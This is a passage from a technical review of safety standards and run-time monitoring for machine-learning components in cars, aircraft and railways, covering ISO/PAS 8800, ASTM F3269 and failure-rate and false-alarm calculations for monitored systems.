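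Both analyses assume that learned models only fill individual units within an architecture that engineers have designed, so the counts do not hold for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Salay and colleagues advised against allowing such networks under ISO 26262. The networks' internal structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain them on slightly different data, so reviewers have no stable parts to assess.

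### What a missing specification costs

Salay and Czarnecki trace the gaps to two causes: engineers often cannot specify what the model should do, and they cannot read how it does it. To compare the two, they scored verification methods (such as reviews, code analysis and proofs) separately from test methods. A recommended method has a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one has a weight of 2. The score is

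total weight of the usable methods ÷ total weight of all methods

averaged over the four ASILs. As an illustration of the weighting, Part 6 lists four methods for handling errors at ASIL D, two recommended and two highly recommended, with a total weight of 6. A team that could use all of them except one highly recommended method would score 4/6, or 67 per cent.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Test methods still usable |
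|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images has neither a complete specification nor a readable structure. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for this case, but its score cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the test methods remain. Engineers can specify the motor-control network's output, so it falls in the second row and keeps nearly all the test methods. The scores measure how many methods remain, but not how many faults those methods would find.

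### Code review and branch coverage

In a code review, engineers read a program to find mistakes such as the forgotten load in the truck's braking calculation. A network has little to read except its parameters, and if one parameter is 0.31, nobody can tell by reading it whether it should have been 0.13. Salay and Czarnecki observe that if a network's logic for recognising pedestrians were readable, reviewers would notice mistakes in it even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

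Branch coverage measures how many of a program's possible decisions the tests have exercised. If no test has taken the branch for a heavy load, engineers can see from the coverage figure that a test is missing. A typical image network, however, runs the same instructions for every image. Its only decisions may be in the non-linear function, which in many networks keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A single photograph will usually trigger both outcomes thousands of times, so one picture of an empty corridor could achieve full branch coverage without any test containing a person.

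Researchers have proposed substitutes for branch coverage, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that activate in at least one test. Salay and Czarnecki accept such measures as a way to preserve the intent of the coverage requirement. But programmers write a branch for a purpose, such as handling heavy loads, whereas nobody assigns a purpose to an individual neuron. Engineers therefore learn little from an inactive neuron about which test is missing. Branch coverage works for decision trees because they have branches, which is a reason to use them where they are accurate enough.

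Failed tests are also harder to deal with in a learned model than in conventional software, where engineers can correct every error that a test reveals. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that Part 6 requires a careful assessment of each failure at every ASIL. A network that classifies 99 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly has 100 known failures, and retraining may fix some of them and introduce others.

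### Replacing the written requirement

Salay and Czarnecki first add a decision, made before development starts, about whether to use machine learning. The team must write a conventional program if one can meet the safety requirement acceptably. For example, "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning because nobody can fully define a pedestrian. But a vehicle that only has to avoid collisions can use the requirement "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", which covers pedestrians and does not need machine learning. The rule would exclude even a small, provable network from motor control if a conventional formula worked well enough.

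Where the team needs machine learning, it writes two documents in place of the complete specification. One is a partial specification containing everything engineers can state about correct behaviour. For example, they may know that moving a pedestrian slightly to the right in the image, or adding snow, should not change the classification. They can use such a rule to generate extra training images, test the finished model, or check its outputs while it runs.

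Partial specifications also need care, because they can exclude real pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that anything eight feet (2.4 metres) or taller is very probably not a pedestrian, and the 2017 paper proposes a similar rule, with a nine-foot threshold, to filter out false detections. But a tall adult with a child on their shoulders can exceed eight feet, and if the detector treats them as one object, an eight-foot filter would remove two real people. If engineers instead define a pedestrian by body parts, they then have to define a leg in pixels, and the definition would leave out many wheelchair users.

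The other document requires the data to cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous. Salay and Czarnecki also want the team to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any less readable choice in the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a test passes, the team should check that the model got the right answer for the right reason.

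### How the two professions work

Even with a revised standard, the people who train models and those who assess safety remain what the National Academies describe as two communities with different norms, standards, governance and culture. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, committee chair George Pappas says that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent.

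Developers usually assume that future inputs will resemble the training data, and they train models to minimise the average error. If one image in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, a network that misses every wheelchair user loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A safety engineer begins with the hazards and would treat these misses as a failure of the whole function.

The National Academies' committee proposes to combine the two by organising development around scenarios. Engineers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set an accuracy target for each one. They train the model on increasing amounts of data and plot its accuracy as a learning curve, from which they can estimate how much data they need to reach the target. If the data would cost too much, they can accept a lower target and deal with the remaining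 errors elsewhere in the system. During training, they give more weight to errors in scenarios where the harm would be more severe.

The committee also keeps the conventional safety engineering rule that the people who verify a system should be separate from those who build it. For machine learning, this means the verification team writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. Developers often split one data set into training and test sets instead. If they never thought to include people carrying umbrellas, both sets will lack them and testing cannot reveal the gap. The committee suggests having several teams write the data requirements independently, since good agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid.

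Testing on separate data does not expose every weakness. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It would pass any test in which the bears also stood in snow. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes, or by using explanation tools that highlight the image regions that influenced the answer.

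Engineers cannot check some assumptions until the system is in use. A novelty detector, for example, should raise an alarm when something appears that the model was not trained for. Engineers can hold back some known objects and test the detector with them, but they cannot know whether these resemble the new objects that will appear in operation. Once they collect data on a new kind of object, they usually add it to the training data, so it is no longer novel. The committee therefore wants a permanent loop in which engineers find novelties in operation, collect data on them and retrain the model. A learned model in an open environment needs a budget for this work for as long as it operates, whereas a conventional project can treat development as largely finished at release.

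### ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

The document applies to AI models, which it defines as constructs that produce predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition covers trained networks but excludes software that only follows predefined rules. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes it as narrower than the definitions in several other ISO standards and the EU AI Act, which could include almost any complex rule-based program.

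*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the document, which sets out an AI safety lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with a safety assurance argument and a set of AI safety requirements, followed by data collection, model development, verification and validation, and then monitoring in operation. Because the team starts with the argument, it knows from the beginning which evidence it will need. If the team later modifies the model, it needs a new approval before putting the model back into service.

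The data has its own lifecycle, from requirements and design through to maintenance. The team must link every AI safety requirement to the corresponding data requirements in both directions. For example, a requirement that a model work equally well on wet and dry roads would be linked to a requirement for enough images of wet roads. If somebody later discovers that half of those images have wrong labels, the team can follow the link back to the safety requirement that is now in doubt.

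Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show how to derive AI safety requirements for a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the steering wheel on motorways. They consider a hazard in which the car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, the perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers the feature, and the driver accepts. They rate the situation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which is only QM (quality management) under ISO 26262. But ISO 21448 has no such exemption and calls for a further risk assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, so a team that stopped at the QM rating would miss the hazard.

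Their example takes requirements from several sources:

| Source | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy drops by less than 1% when the GPS position is off by 5 metres |
| Reliability | At least 99% correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy varies by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas |
| Safety analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, alert the driver and slow down within 100 milliseconds |
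| Known weaknesses | Check camera calibration and GPS accuracy every ten minutes |

These requirements are far more specific than "detect the motorway reliably", and engineers can test them. But precise numbers can still be wrong. The software has to produce a result at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each result counts as a classification, the 99 per cent target allows 1,800 errors in that time, while the other half of the same requirement allows only one.

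Even one error in ten hours may be too many. At 100 kilometres per hour, that is one error per 1,000 kilometres. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres, so no more than one error in 1,000 may lead to such an event. Somebody would have to show that this holds, for instance with data on how often drivers notice the mistake. The example is only a proof of concept, and the paper proposes comparing test results with the risk target and tightening the requirements if necessary. A real project would need to do the calculation above before settling on any of the numbers.

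Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the system-level safety requirements as given and requires a traceable connection to the AI-level ones, but provides no specific method for making that connection. Two teams could therefore follow the same lifecycle and arrive at very different accuracy targets for the same hazard.

### A neural estimator of battery charge

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies the combination of standards to a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, charging can continue after the battery is full. The battery may then overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that produce more heat. Conventional estimators count the charge flowing in and out and combine this with voltage measurements and a physical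 model. Neural networks have become popular because batteries behave in complex, non-linear ways, but under Salay and Czarnecki's first rule a team would have to show that the conventional method is not good enough.

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO/PAS 8800 to the estimator's trained network and ISO 26262 to everything else, including the conventional software that prepares the network's inputs. They left out ISO 21448 because the estimator uses no cameras or other complex sensors. They also surrounded the network with a simple monitor that can use voltage and temperature to block a dangerous estimate.

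They then treated the whole estimator as a sensor, because ISO 26262 already lists the ways sensors fail: the signal can leave its valid range, have a constant offset, get stuck or oscillate. They assigned each safety measure in that list to either the monitor or the network. The monitor's measures can go through conventional tests, while the network's need AI-specific evidence, along with checks that the training data is good and stays valid as conditions change.

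The method is practical because it limits the unfamiliar work to one component, but it depends on the monitor catching every dangerous failure of the network. Skoglund and colleagues note that where the monitor cannot do this, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. A sensor shared by the network and the monitor would also be a weak point, as in the motor-control example.

**Fault injection.** To test how the network reacts to faulty inputs, they took a trained network from other researchers that estimates the charge from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature. They held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the new estimates with the original ones. Each of the three inputs was a 64-bit number, and they tested bits 3 to 64, giving 372 combinations of input, bit and value.

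Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The most important factor was whether the fault hit the exponent, the part of the number that sets its order of magnitude. Timing also mattered: with one bit of the voltage stuck at 1, large errors appeared only once the charge had fallen below about 44 per cent.

The number format explains this pattern. The software scales all inputs to between 0 and 1. For these values, most of the tested exponent bits are already 1, so holding them at 1 changes nothing. Setting bit 12 to 1 doubles a value between 0.5 and 1, and setting bit 11 to 1 quadruples a value between 0.25 and 0.5. The bit 11 fault therefore has no effect until the scaled voltage falls below 0.5.

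Both operations give results above 1, so a simple range check would catch them before they reached the network. Holding a leading exponent bit at 0 is harder to detect because it can shrink a reading to almost zero, which is still inside the permitted range. A check for sudden jumps would catch this fault if it occurred during operation, but not if it was there from the start.

One result does concern the network itself. When bits were stuck at 0, the temperature input changed more than the other two inputs but affected the estimate least. Engineers could not have predicted this from the size of the input error, because the network weights its inputs differently and nobody can read those weights directly. With a conventional formula, they could have worked out the effect on paper.

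Skoglund and colleagues identify underestimation as the most serious hazard, but they report errors without their sign, so an estimate ten points too high counts the same as one ten points too low. The network's training data came from discharge cycles, while the hazard occurs during charging. They argue that the results are illustrative for charging too, but did not test this. They also set no limit for acceptable error and left testing the monitor for future work. The study shows that the network needs protection from faulty inputs, but an assessor could not yet conclude that the proposed design provides it.

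### The SAFEXPLAIN project

The partners in the EU project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, wanted to adapt the development process, the software architecture and the computing platform together, because a change to one affects the others. *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, published in the EU's research database CORDIS, describes the project's first 18 months.

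The partners defined a functional safety lifecycle for AI, which covers how to set up training and validation data, train a model and run it in operation. They also designed several architectures for the different roles the AI may have. The AI may only provide additional safety-related information, intervene in managing the system's safety, or carry out the safety function itself. The last role corresponds to usage level A1 in TR 5469.

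Additional software checks whether a prediction can be trusted. The input may differ from the training data, for example when a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people. The model may also be unreliable on familiar inputs, or the image may contain too little information, for example when two objects overlap. These cases need different remedies. More training data may help with the dog, but not with a person hidden behind someone else.

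The partners chose a car, a railway and a space application as demonstrators. By March 2024 they had moved all three to the target computer, an NVIDIA Orin, and built a smaller example from the elements the three shared. CORDIS gives no error rates or test results for the demonstrators, so at that point they showed that the software could run on the platform, but not that it was safe. In the project's last month, one partner published exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which describes how the intended function should work in specific situations in each of the three domains. The National Academies' committee recommends such a catalogue as a starting point for the requirements.

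According to CORDIS, "relevant entities in the domain" assessed the lifecycle positively, but CORDIS does not name them or give their criteria. The statement also concerns only the lifecycle, which describes how to work, so a manufacturer that adopts it still has to show that its own model is good enough.

### Complete records of a weak model

One objection to a favourable verdict on a process is that a team can complete every step and still produce a bad model. It can write the requirements, link each one to the data, record the training and file the test reports. But if a data requirement calls for images of pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars, just ten such images would satisfy the wording, and the table linking requirements to data would have no gaps.

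The objection has some basis in ISO 26262, which for software relies on prescribed methods instead of a failure rate. Engineers have decades of experience with which methods prevent which mistakes in conventional software. They have much less of this experience with machine learning, and in 2018 Salay and Czarnecki found that the field had neither agreed on nor documented most of its good practices.

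Defenders of the process can reply that it now includes more than records. The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 includes testing the AI system on its own and in the vehicle, and Abbaspour and colleagues want to compare the results with a risk target. A separate verification team with its own data would probably discover that ten images were not enough. Records also make weaknesses easier to find, because an assessor can see the number ten in them and object to it, while nobody can read the model itself.

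The reply is convincing as long as the requirements contain numbers derived from the hazard. If they contain only words such as "sufficient" or "representative", the team decides for itself when it has finished. An assessor should therefore first check where each threshold came from, and only then whether the documents are complete. Whether the tests can support a strict threshold depends on statistics, not on the quality of the documents.

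### Problems that are not special to AI

Nolte and colleagues, from a German university and companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, think engineers blame AI for too much. Many of the difficulties come from the open world in which automated vehicles drive. Nobody can foresee every situation on a public road, whether the software is a neural network or hand-written code. Systems with many interacting parts also behave unexpectedly, even without AI.

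In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked cars. The automated vehicle drives too fast to stop because its designers never specified that hidden areas may contain people. A hand-written program based on the same specification would make the same mistake. The choice of technology makes a difference only after engineers have found the omission. If they use machine learning, they need training data with labelled hidden areas.

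A team can analyse hazards and define safe behaviour once, before choosing a technology, and use the results for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. This avoids a separate AI hazard analysis that would repeat most of the work.

But Nolte and colleagues agree that some problems are specific to AI. Engineers cannot inspect a network as they would a conventional design, a slight change in the input can greatly change its output, and its safety depends on the quality of its data and labels. The battery estimator is an example. It takes three inputs and does not have to deal with pedestrians, weather or unfamiliar objects, so very little of its difficulty comes from operating in an open world. Skoglund and colleagues still could not explain from the inputs alone why a large temperature error had so little effect. A team that has done an excellent hazard analysis will face the same difficulty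 when it has to explain how its own network reacts to a faulty sensor.

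## Putting a qualified monitor around an unqualified model

A network such as the battery estimator will sometimes be wrong, even with careful data preparation and testing, and nobody can list in advance all the situations where this will happen. The adaptation route compensates mainly by limiting what a wrong output can do. The network proposes an action, and a simpler component, developed to the required integrity level, checks it. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over or the machine goes to its safe state. IEC 61508 lists this technique as a safety bag, and most engineers now call the checking component a monitor.

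*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) derives the conditions for this technique from the standards. The monitor takes over the SIL or ASIL that the hazard analysis assigned to the learned component. Engineers may then treat the learned component as not safety-related, provided they show that it is sufficiently independent of the monitor, as in an ASIL decomposition.

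Morikawa and Matsubara compare monitoring with four other concepts: redundant networks, an assessed development process, a measured failure rate and a good record in previous use. They credit only monitoring with assuring the safety of the whole system. The other four give confidence in the network's outputs, its development process, or both.

A SIL 2 function with a monitor still needs SIL 2 development, but only for the monitor's few hundred lines of readable code, not the model's millions of parameters.

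### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

The idea is older than modern machine learning. In 1998 Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture for control systems, in which a high-performance controller runs the machine and a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by to take over. Sha, who applied it to aerospace in 2001, described this as using "simplicity to control complexity". Aviation engineers later called the approach run-time assurance, and in 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published F3269, which applies it to unmanned aircraft. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, recounts this history and explains the reasoning behind the standard's second edition.

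The standard divides the system into five parts:

| Part | What it does | Needs full assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, for example steering by camera | No |
| Input manager | Checks that sensor data are valid and consistent before the other assured parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Watches for misbehaviour and selects a recovery function | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the complex function or from a recovery function | Yes |
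| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state, often with lower performance | Yes |

Suppose a company wants a drone with a learned controller to inspect power lines. The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach the assurance level that the controller's job demands. If the job demands DAL A, all four need DAL A.

The engineers then define the range of conditions in which the controller is supposed to work, using relevant dimensions such as speed, sensor range or field of view. Everywhere in this range, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the drone safe, however well the learned controller flies. A monitor that relies on satellite positioning may not work in a narrow valley, and a recovery function that makes the drone hover may not work in a strong wind. The engineers can fill these gaps with another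 monitor or recovery function, or they can forbid flights in those conditions.

The threshold at which the monitor intervenes has to lie well inside the real safety limit, because the drone keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem, the switch operates and the recovery function takes effect. The engineers also decide whether the learned controller may resume control once the drone is back in its normal range. If it can do so immediately, the drone may alternate rapidly between the learned controller and the recovery function, which engineers call chattering. A common remedy is to make the condition for returning to the learned controller stricter than the condition for leaving it.

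The monitor can check either the behaviour of the whole aircraft or the output of the complex function. Engineers can monitor the aircraft's behaviour without knowing anything about the network. They can enforce limits on altitude, speed or area, which makes this a practical way to keep a system inside its operational design domain. But the monitor reacts only once the aircraft has begun to behave incorrectly. Checking the function's output allows an earlier reaction, if engineers can define a bad output.

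Engineers also have to protect the monitor from the unassured data it checks, because a bad output can make it fail. In most programming languages, a failed calculation can produce a special value called "not a number", and checking whether that value is greater than a limit returns false. A monitor that stops the drone when the deviation is greater than five metres would therefore do nothing if the network's reported deviation were "not a number". Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was discussing whether to send the complex function's output through the input manager for this kind of conditioning.

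### The ELEKTRA railway interlocking

An interlocking is equipment that stops a signaller from setting points and signals in a way that could make trains collide. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite an Austrian SIL 4 railway interlocking called ELEKTRA as a precedent for monitored AI. By their account, the safety bag checked the AI. One of their sources is the engineer Norbert Theuretzbacher.

In an earlier description that Theuretzbacher co-wrote, the AI is itself the monitor. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) specifies a safety module whose task is to guarantee the safety of the system. The module is a production system, a program made of if-then rules, which counted as AI in the 1980s. The prototype for ELEKTRA was to contain about 100 to 200 safety assertions in this form.

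Such rules are very different from a neural network. For example, one rule might be that a signal can show green only if the points ahead are locked and the track beyond them is empty. A railway engineer can read that rule, compare it with the operating regulations and test it. If there are 200 rules, the engineer can review them all.

The finished ELEKTRA system had two channels with different designs, so that a design mistake in one would not recur in the other. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that development began in 1985, the first installation began operating in 1989, and about 15 were running by the time they wrote. The designers triplicated the computers to protect against hardware faults and allowed a failed one to rejoin without stopping the system. Thales' product page *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* also covers ELEKTRA and lists it at SIL 4 with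 two different software channels.

ELEKTRA is good evidence that engineers can build a SIL 4 system around two diverse channels, and that explicit safety rules are a realistic basis for a checker. It is much weaker evidence that a monitor can make an unqualified learned model acceptable at SIL 4, although the survey's account could be read that way. An assessor would probably object if a manufacturer cited ELEKTRA as a precedent for a neural network that processes camera images.

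Railways also suit this kind of check. The interlocking receives reports on which track sections are occupied and how the points are set, so the checker does not have to locate trains from images.

### Aircraft taxiing

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applied F3269 to a network that does have to interpret images. The network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of the runway or taxiway, and a controller steers accordingly. Collins Aerospace did the work using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, with funding from DARPA, the US military research agency.

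Cofer uses a monitor because of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, which requires developers to show that a program does what its requirements call for and nothing else. Developers do this partly by tracing code to requirements, which is impossible for a network. Cofer accepts that the network may behave unexpectedly and uses the architecture to keep that behaviour from affecting safety.

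The aircraft has to stay on the paved surface, and it should not stop on the runway unnecessarily. Three conventional monitors estimate the same deviation from the centre line as the network does:

| Monitor | How it estimates the deviation | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity from the GPS signal over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or has the larger error |
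| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate | If neither of the others is available |

Another component continually selects the monitor with the most reliable estimate. The vision monitor also corrects the GPS monitor's position, since small velocity errors would otherwise accumulate. A contingency manager then commands the aircraft to move at normal speed, slow down or halt, based on its position and where it would stop if it braked now.

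An invented example shows why the slow command is useful. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off the correct heading. If the system takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, it travels another 30 metres before stopping and drifts 2.6 metres sideways. At 5 metres per second, it drifts less than 0.8 metres. If the wheels must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, the monitor has to order a halt at 5.4 metres at the higher speed but only at 7.2 metres at the lower speed, with both limits reduced to allow for the monitor's own error. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, so some halts become unnecessary.

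Cofer's team automatically generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that both components are correct. The proof covers the logic that chooses a command, but not the accuracy of the GPS signal.

To test the design, Cofer deliberately trained the network badly. One version, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases, and Cofer concludes that the system stayed safe despite the network's defects.

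These were demonstrations, and Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed deviations or unnecessary halts. They show that the components work together and can handle a gross defect, but an engineer cannot derive a SIL or DAL from them. The vision monitor and the network also both use camera images, so low sun could affect both. Preferring GPS reduces this problem when GPS is available.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) continues this work by combining run-time monitoring with statistical analysis of a similar network, guided by the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning. *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* (Warwick) reports that Boeing has also demonstrated learned taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a joint project with that regulator.

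Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component, which determines whether the approach can work elsewhere. They can for taxiing, because satellites and accelerometers measure the aircraft's position without interpreting images, but no comparable instrument measures whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road.

### A conventional driving stack beside a learned one

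This question becomes harder for car makers as they move to larger models. Older automated driving software uses separate components to detect objects, track them, predict their movement and plan a path. NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to car makers, describes a newer approach in its safety report called end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns sensor data into a trajectory. Its Halos safety system, announced in March 2025, combines hardware and software with what the company calls "an advanced algorithmic safety layer". NVIDIA also recommends putting guardrails around generative AI and measuring its uncertainty well.

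One way to build such a layer is to run a conventional driving program alongside the learned model. The learned model proposes a trajectory. The conventional program builds its own list of obstacles, for example from radar and laser measurements, and calculates whether the trajectory keeps enough distance from each. If the trajectory comes too close to an obstacle, the car brakes or follows a trajectory from the conventional program instead.

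The conventional program needs its own obstacle list because an end-to-end model may not produce one. If detection and planning are separate components, engineers can compare the objects detected by the network with those detected by the radar before path planning begins. An end-to-end model may give them only a finished trajectory to check, and the trajectory alone doesn't show whether a pedestrian is in the way.

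Engineers also have to decide which program takes priority when the two disagree. Suppose steam rises from a manhole and the laser scanner reports an obstacle, while the learned model correctly continues. If the conventional program always takes priority, the car brakes for steam and loses much of the learned model's benefit. If the learned model can override the conventional program, it is performing a safety function again and needs the evidence that the architecture was supposed to make unnecessary. A compromise is to let the conventional program intervene only when a collision is imminent, which lets the learned model drive more freely but leaves the car less time and distance to recover.

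Adding a second program is therefore not enough to establish an integrity level. An assessor would also need to know which program has priority, which sensors and computers the two share, how often the learned model proposes an unsafe trajectory, and what proportion of those the conventional program lets through.

Robots controlled by large models raise similar problems. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that filters for harmful text give these robots little protection, because an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. They recommend checking planned actions against physical constraints and adding run-time assurance and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. It is easy to check whether a robot arm stays within a speed or force limit, but harder to check whether it should be moving towards a particular person at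 all.

### Calculating the failure rate

A monitored system fails dangerously when the AI produces an unsafe output and the monitor misses it. If the recovery function always works, then

dangerous rate = unsafe output rate × chance that the monitor misses it

Suppose the AI produces an unsafe output once in 100 hours, or 0.01 times per hour, and the monitor misses one in 20,000 of them, which is a chance of 0.00005. The dangerous rate is

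0.01 × 0.00005 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is five failures in 10 million hours, which is numerically within SIL 2. The architecture is attractive because the rate without the monitor would be a thousand times too high even for SIL 1.

The chance of a miss in the formula has to be the chance *when the AI is wrong*. A monitor that works perfectly on ordinary days may fail on exactly the days when the AI does. Suppose that 1 per cent of the unsafe outputs have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a dirty lens in front of a camera they share. These outputs alone contribute

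0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per hour

The remaining 99 per cent add only about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The total of about one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1, so the system meets no SIL.

Improving the monitor's algorithm would not help, because the shared cause would leave the rate at 10⁻⁴ even if the monitor caught every other unsafe output. To stay within SIL 2 in this example, no more than about one unsafe output in 20,000 may have a shared cause. Engineers meet this limit by removing what the monitor and the model share, for instance by giving the monitor its own sensor, power supply and computer.

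Some shared causes of failure are deliberate. Feng and colleagues describe attacks in which false signals corrupt a vehicle's satellite positioning or impair a laser scanner's obstacle detection. If the monitor and the AI both rely on GPS, one false signal can mislead both. An analysis that considers only accidental faults would miss such attacks.

The recovery function can fail as well. If it fails once in 1,000 times, it adds

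0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is 20 times the original result and uses up the whole allowance for SIL 1. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often fallback routines succeed, and how quickly, after engineers inject faults. Teams can easily neglect such tests, because the backup controller is by design the simpler component and rarely has to act.

All these results depend on how a team counts unsafe outputs. If a camera network misses a person in 30 successive frames, the team should count this as one unsafe event, because the monitor has to prevent one collision. Counting every frame would make the AI look worse and could make the monitor look better, since the monitor may flag the error in 29 of the 30 frames and still react too late.

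### Calculating false alarms

A monitor's usefulness depends on how many unsafe outputs it misses and how often it intervenes when nothing is wrong. The first measure is not enough by itself, because a monitor that stopped the machine permanently would never miss an unsafe output.

Suppose a monitor makes one check a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of them. With 3,600 checks an hour, it stops the machine

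3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 times per hour

Frequent false alarms might lead warehouse staff to turn the monitor off within a week, and on a motorway the unnecessary stops would be dangerous from the first day. If the operator accepts one unnecessary stop in 1,000 hours, a monitor that checks once per second can raise a false alarm in at most about 3 of every 10 million checks.

One remedy is to intervene only after three failed checks in a row. False alarms usually are not independent, because glare or a wet lens lasts for many seconds, so three in a row will usually occur more often than the once in a billion attempts that independence would imply. The extra two checks also delay a justified intervention by two seconds. In that time, a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 56 metres, and a warehouse truck at walking pace travels about three.

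Engineers can also raise the monitor's threshold, which reduces false alarms but lets more unsafe outputs through. To reduce both errors, they need better information, such as another sensor or a more accurate model of how the machine moves.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues mention cascading errors as another risk in systems with several safety functions. For example, an unnecessary stop by one truck might block an aisle and trigger the protective stops of the trucks behind it. A team that evaluates each monitor by itself would not find this problem. F3269 allows a milder response, since engineers may provide several recovery functions and reduce the system's capabilities in steps, as Cofer did with the slow command.

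### Why perception is hard to check

A monitor can check a steering command against a limit, but it can't check a camera network's obstacle detection this way. "Empty road" is a valid output even when a child is standing there, so to catch the error, the monitor would have to detect the child on its own.

Besides adding a radar or laser scanner, engineers have several partial solutions. They can check whether the network's outputs are consistent over time, since a child detected in one frame should not be missing from the next. They can also test whether the current image resembles the training images, or have the network estimate its own uncertainty.

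*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) pursues the last of these for aircraft that determine their position from images of the runway. Each position estimate comes with an uncertainty, so a monitor can reject estimates that are too uncertain for a landing. But a network also learns to predict its uncertainty from data, so an unusual runway that leads to a wrong position may also lead to a wrong uncertainty. The unusual runway would then be a shared cause of both errors, like the one in the calculation above.

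A team should therefore not put a learned uncertainty estimate into the formula as if it came from an independent monitor. The estimate can still help by reducing the number of unsafe outputs that reach the monitor.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from the training data. In one common design, engineers run the training images through the network and record the values in one of its layers. In operation, the detector measures how far the values for a new image are from the recorded ones, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Other designs examine the image directly. Cofer's list of possible monitors includes both kinds, along with checks on the network's outputs and on the state of the aircraft.

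In the 2025 motor-control tests by Scholz and colleagues, the best detector for constant sensor offsets missed about 35 per cent of samples even at the largest offset. If a monitor missed the same share of unsafe outputs, an AI that produced one unsafe output every 100 hours would have a dangerous failure rate of 0.0035 per hour, which is 350 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The detector also had a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean about 108 unnecessary stops an hour with one check a second. Results from motor currents may not apply to camera images, and combining several samples could improve both error rates, but a detector would have to improve by orders of magnitude before it could serve as the only monitor.

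The detector estimates whether the input is familiar, but the safety function depends on whether the output is right. More training data or a better distance measure would not remove this basic limitation. A network can misjudge an ordinary street scene that resembles thousands of training images, and the detector will not react. It can also handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, such as the first snow of the year, and the detector will stop the car unnecessarily. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) adds that such detectors depend on the particular model and data set and give no deterministic guarantee that a safety requirement holds.

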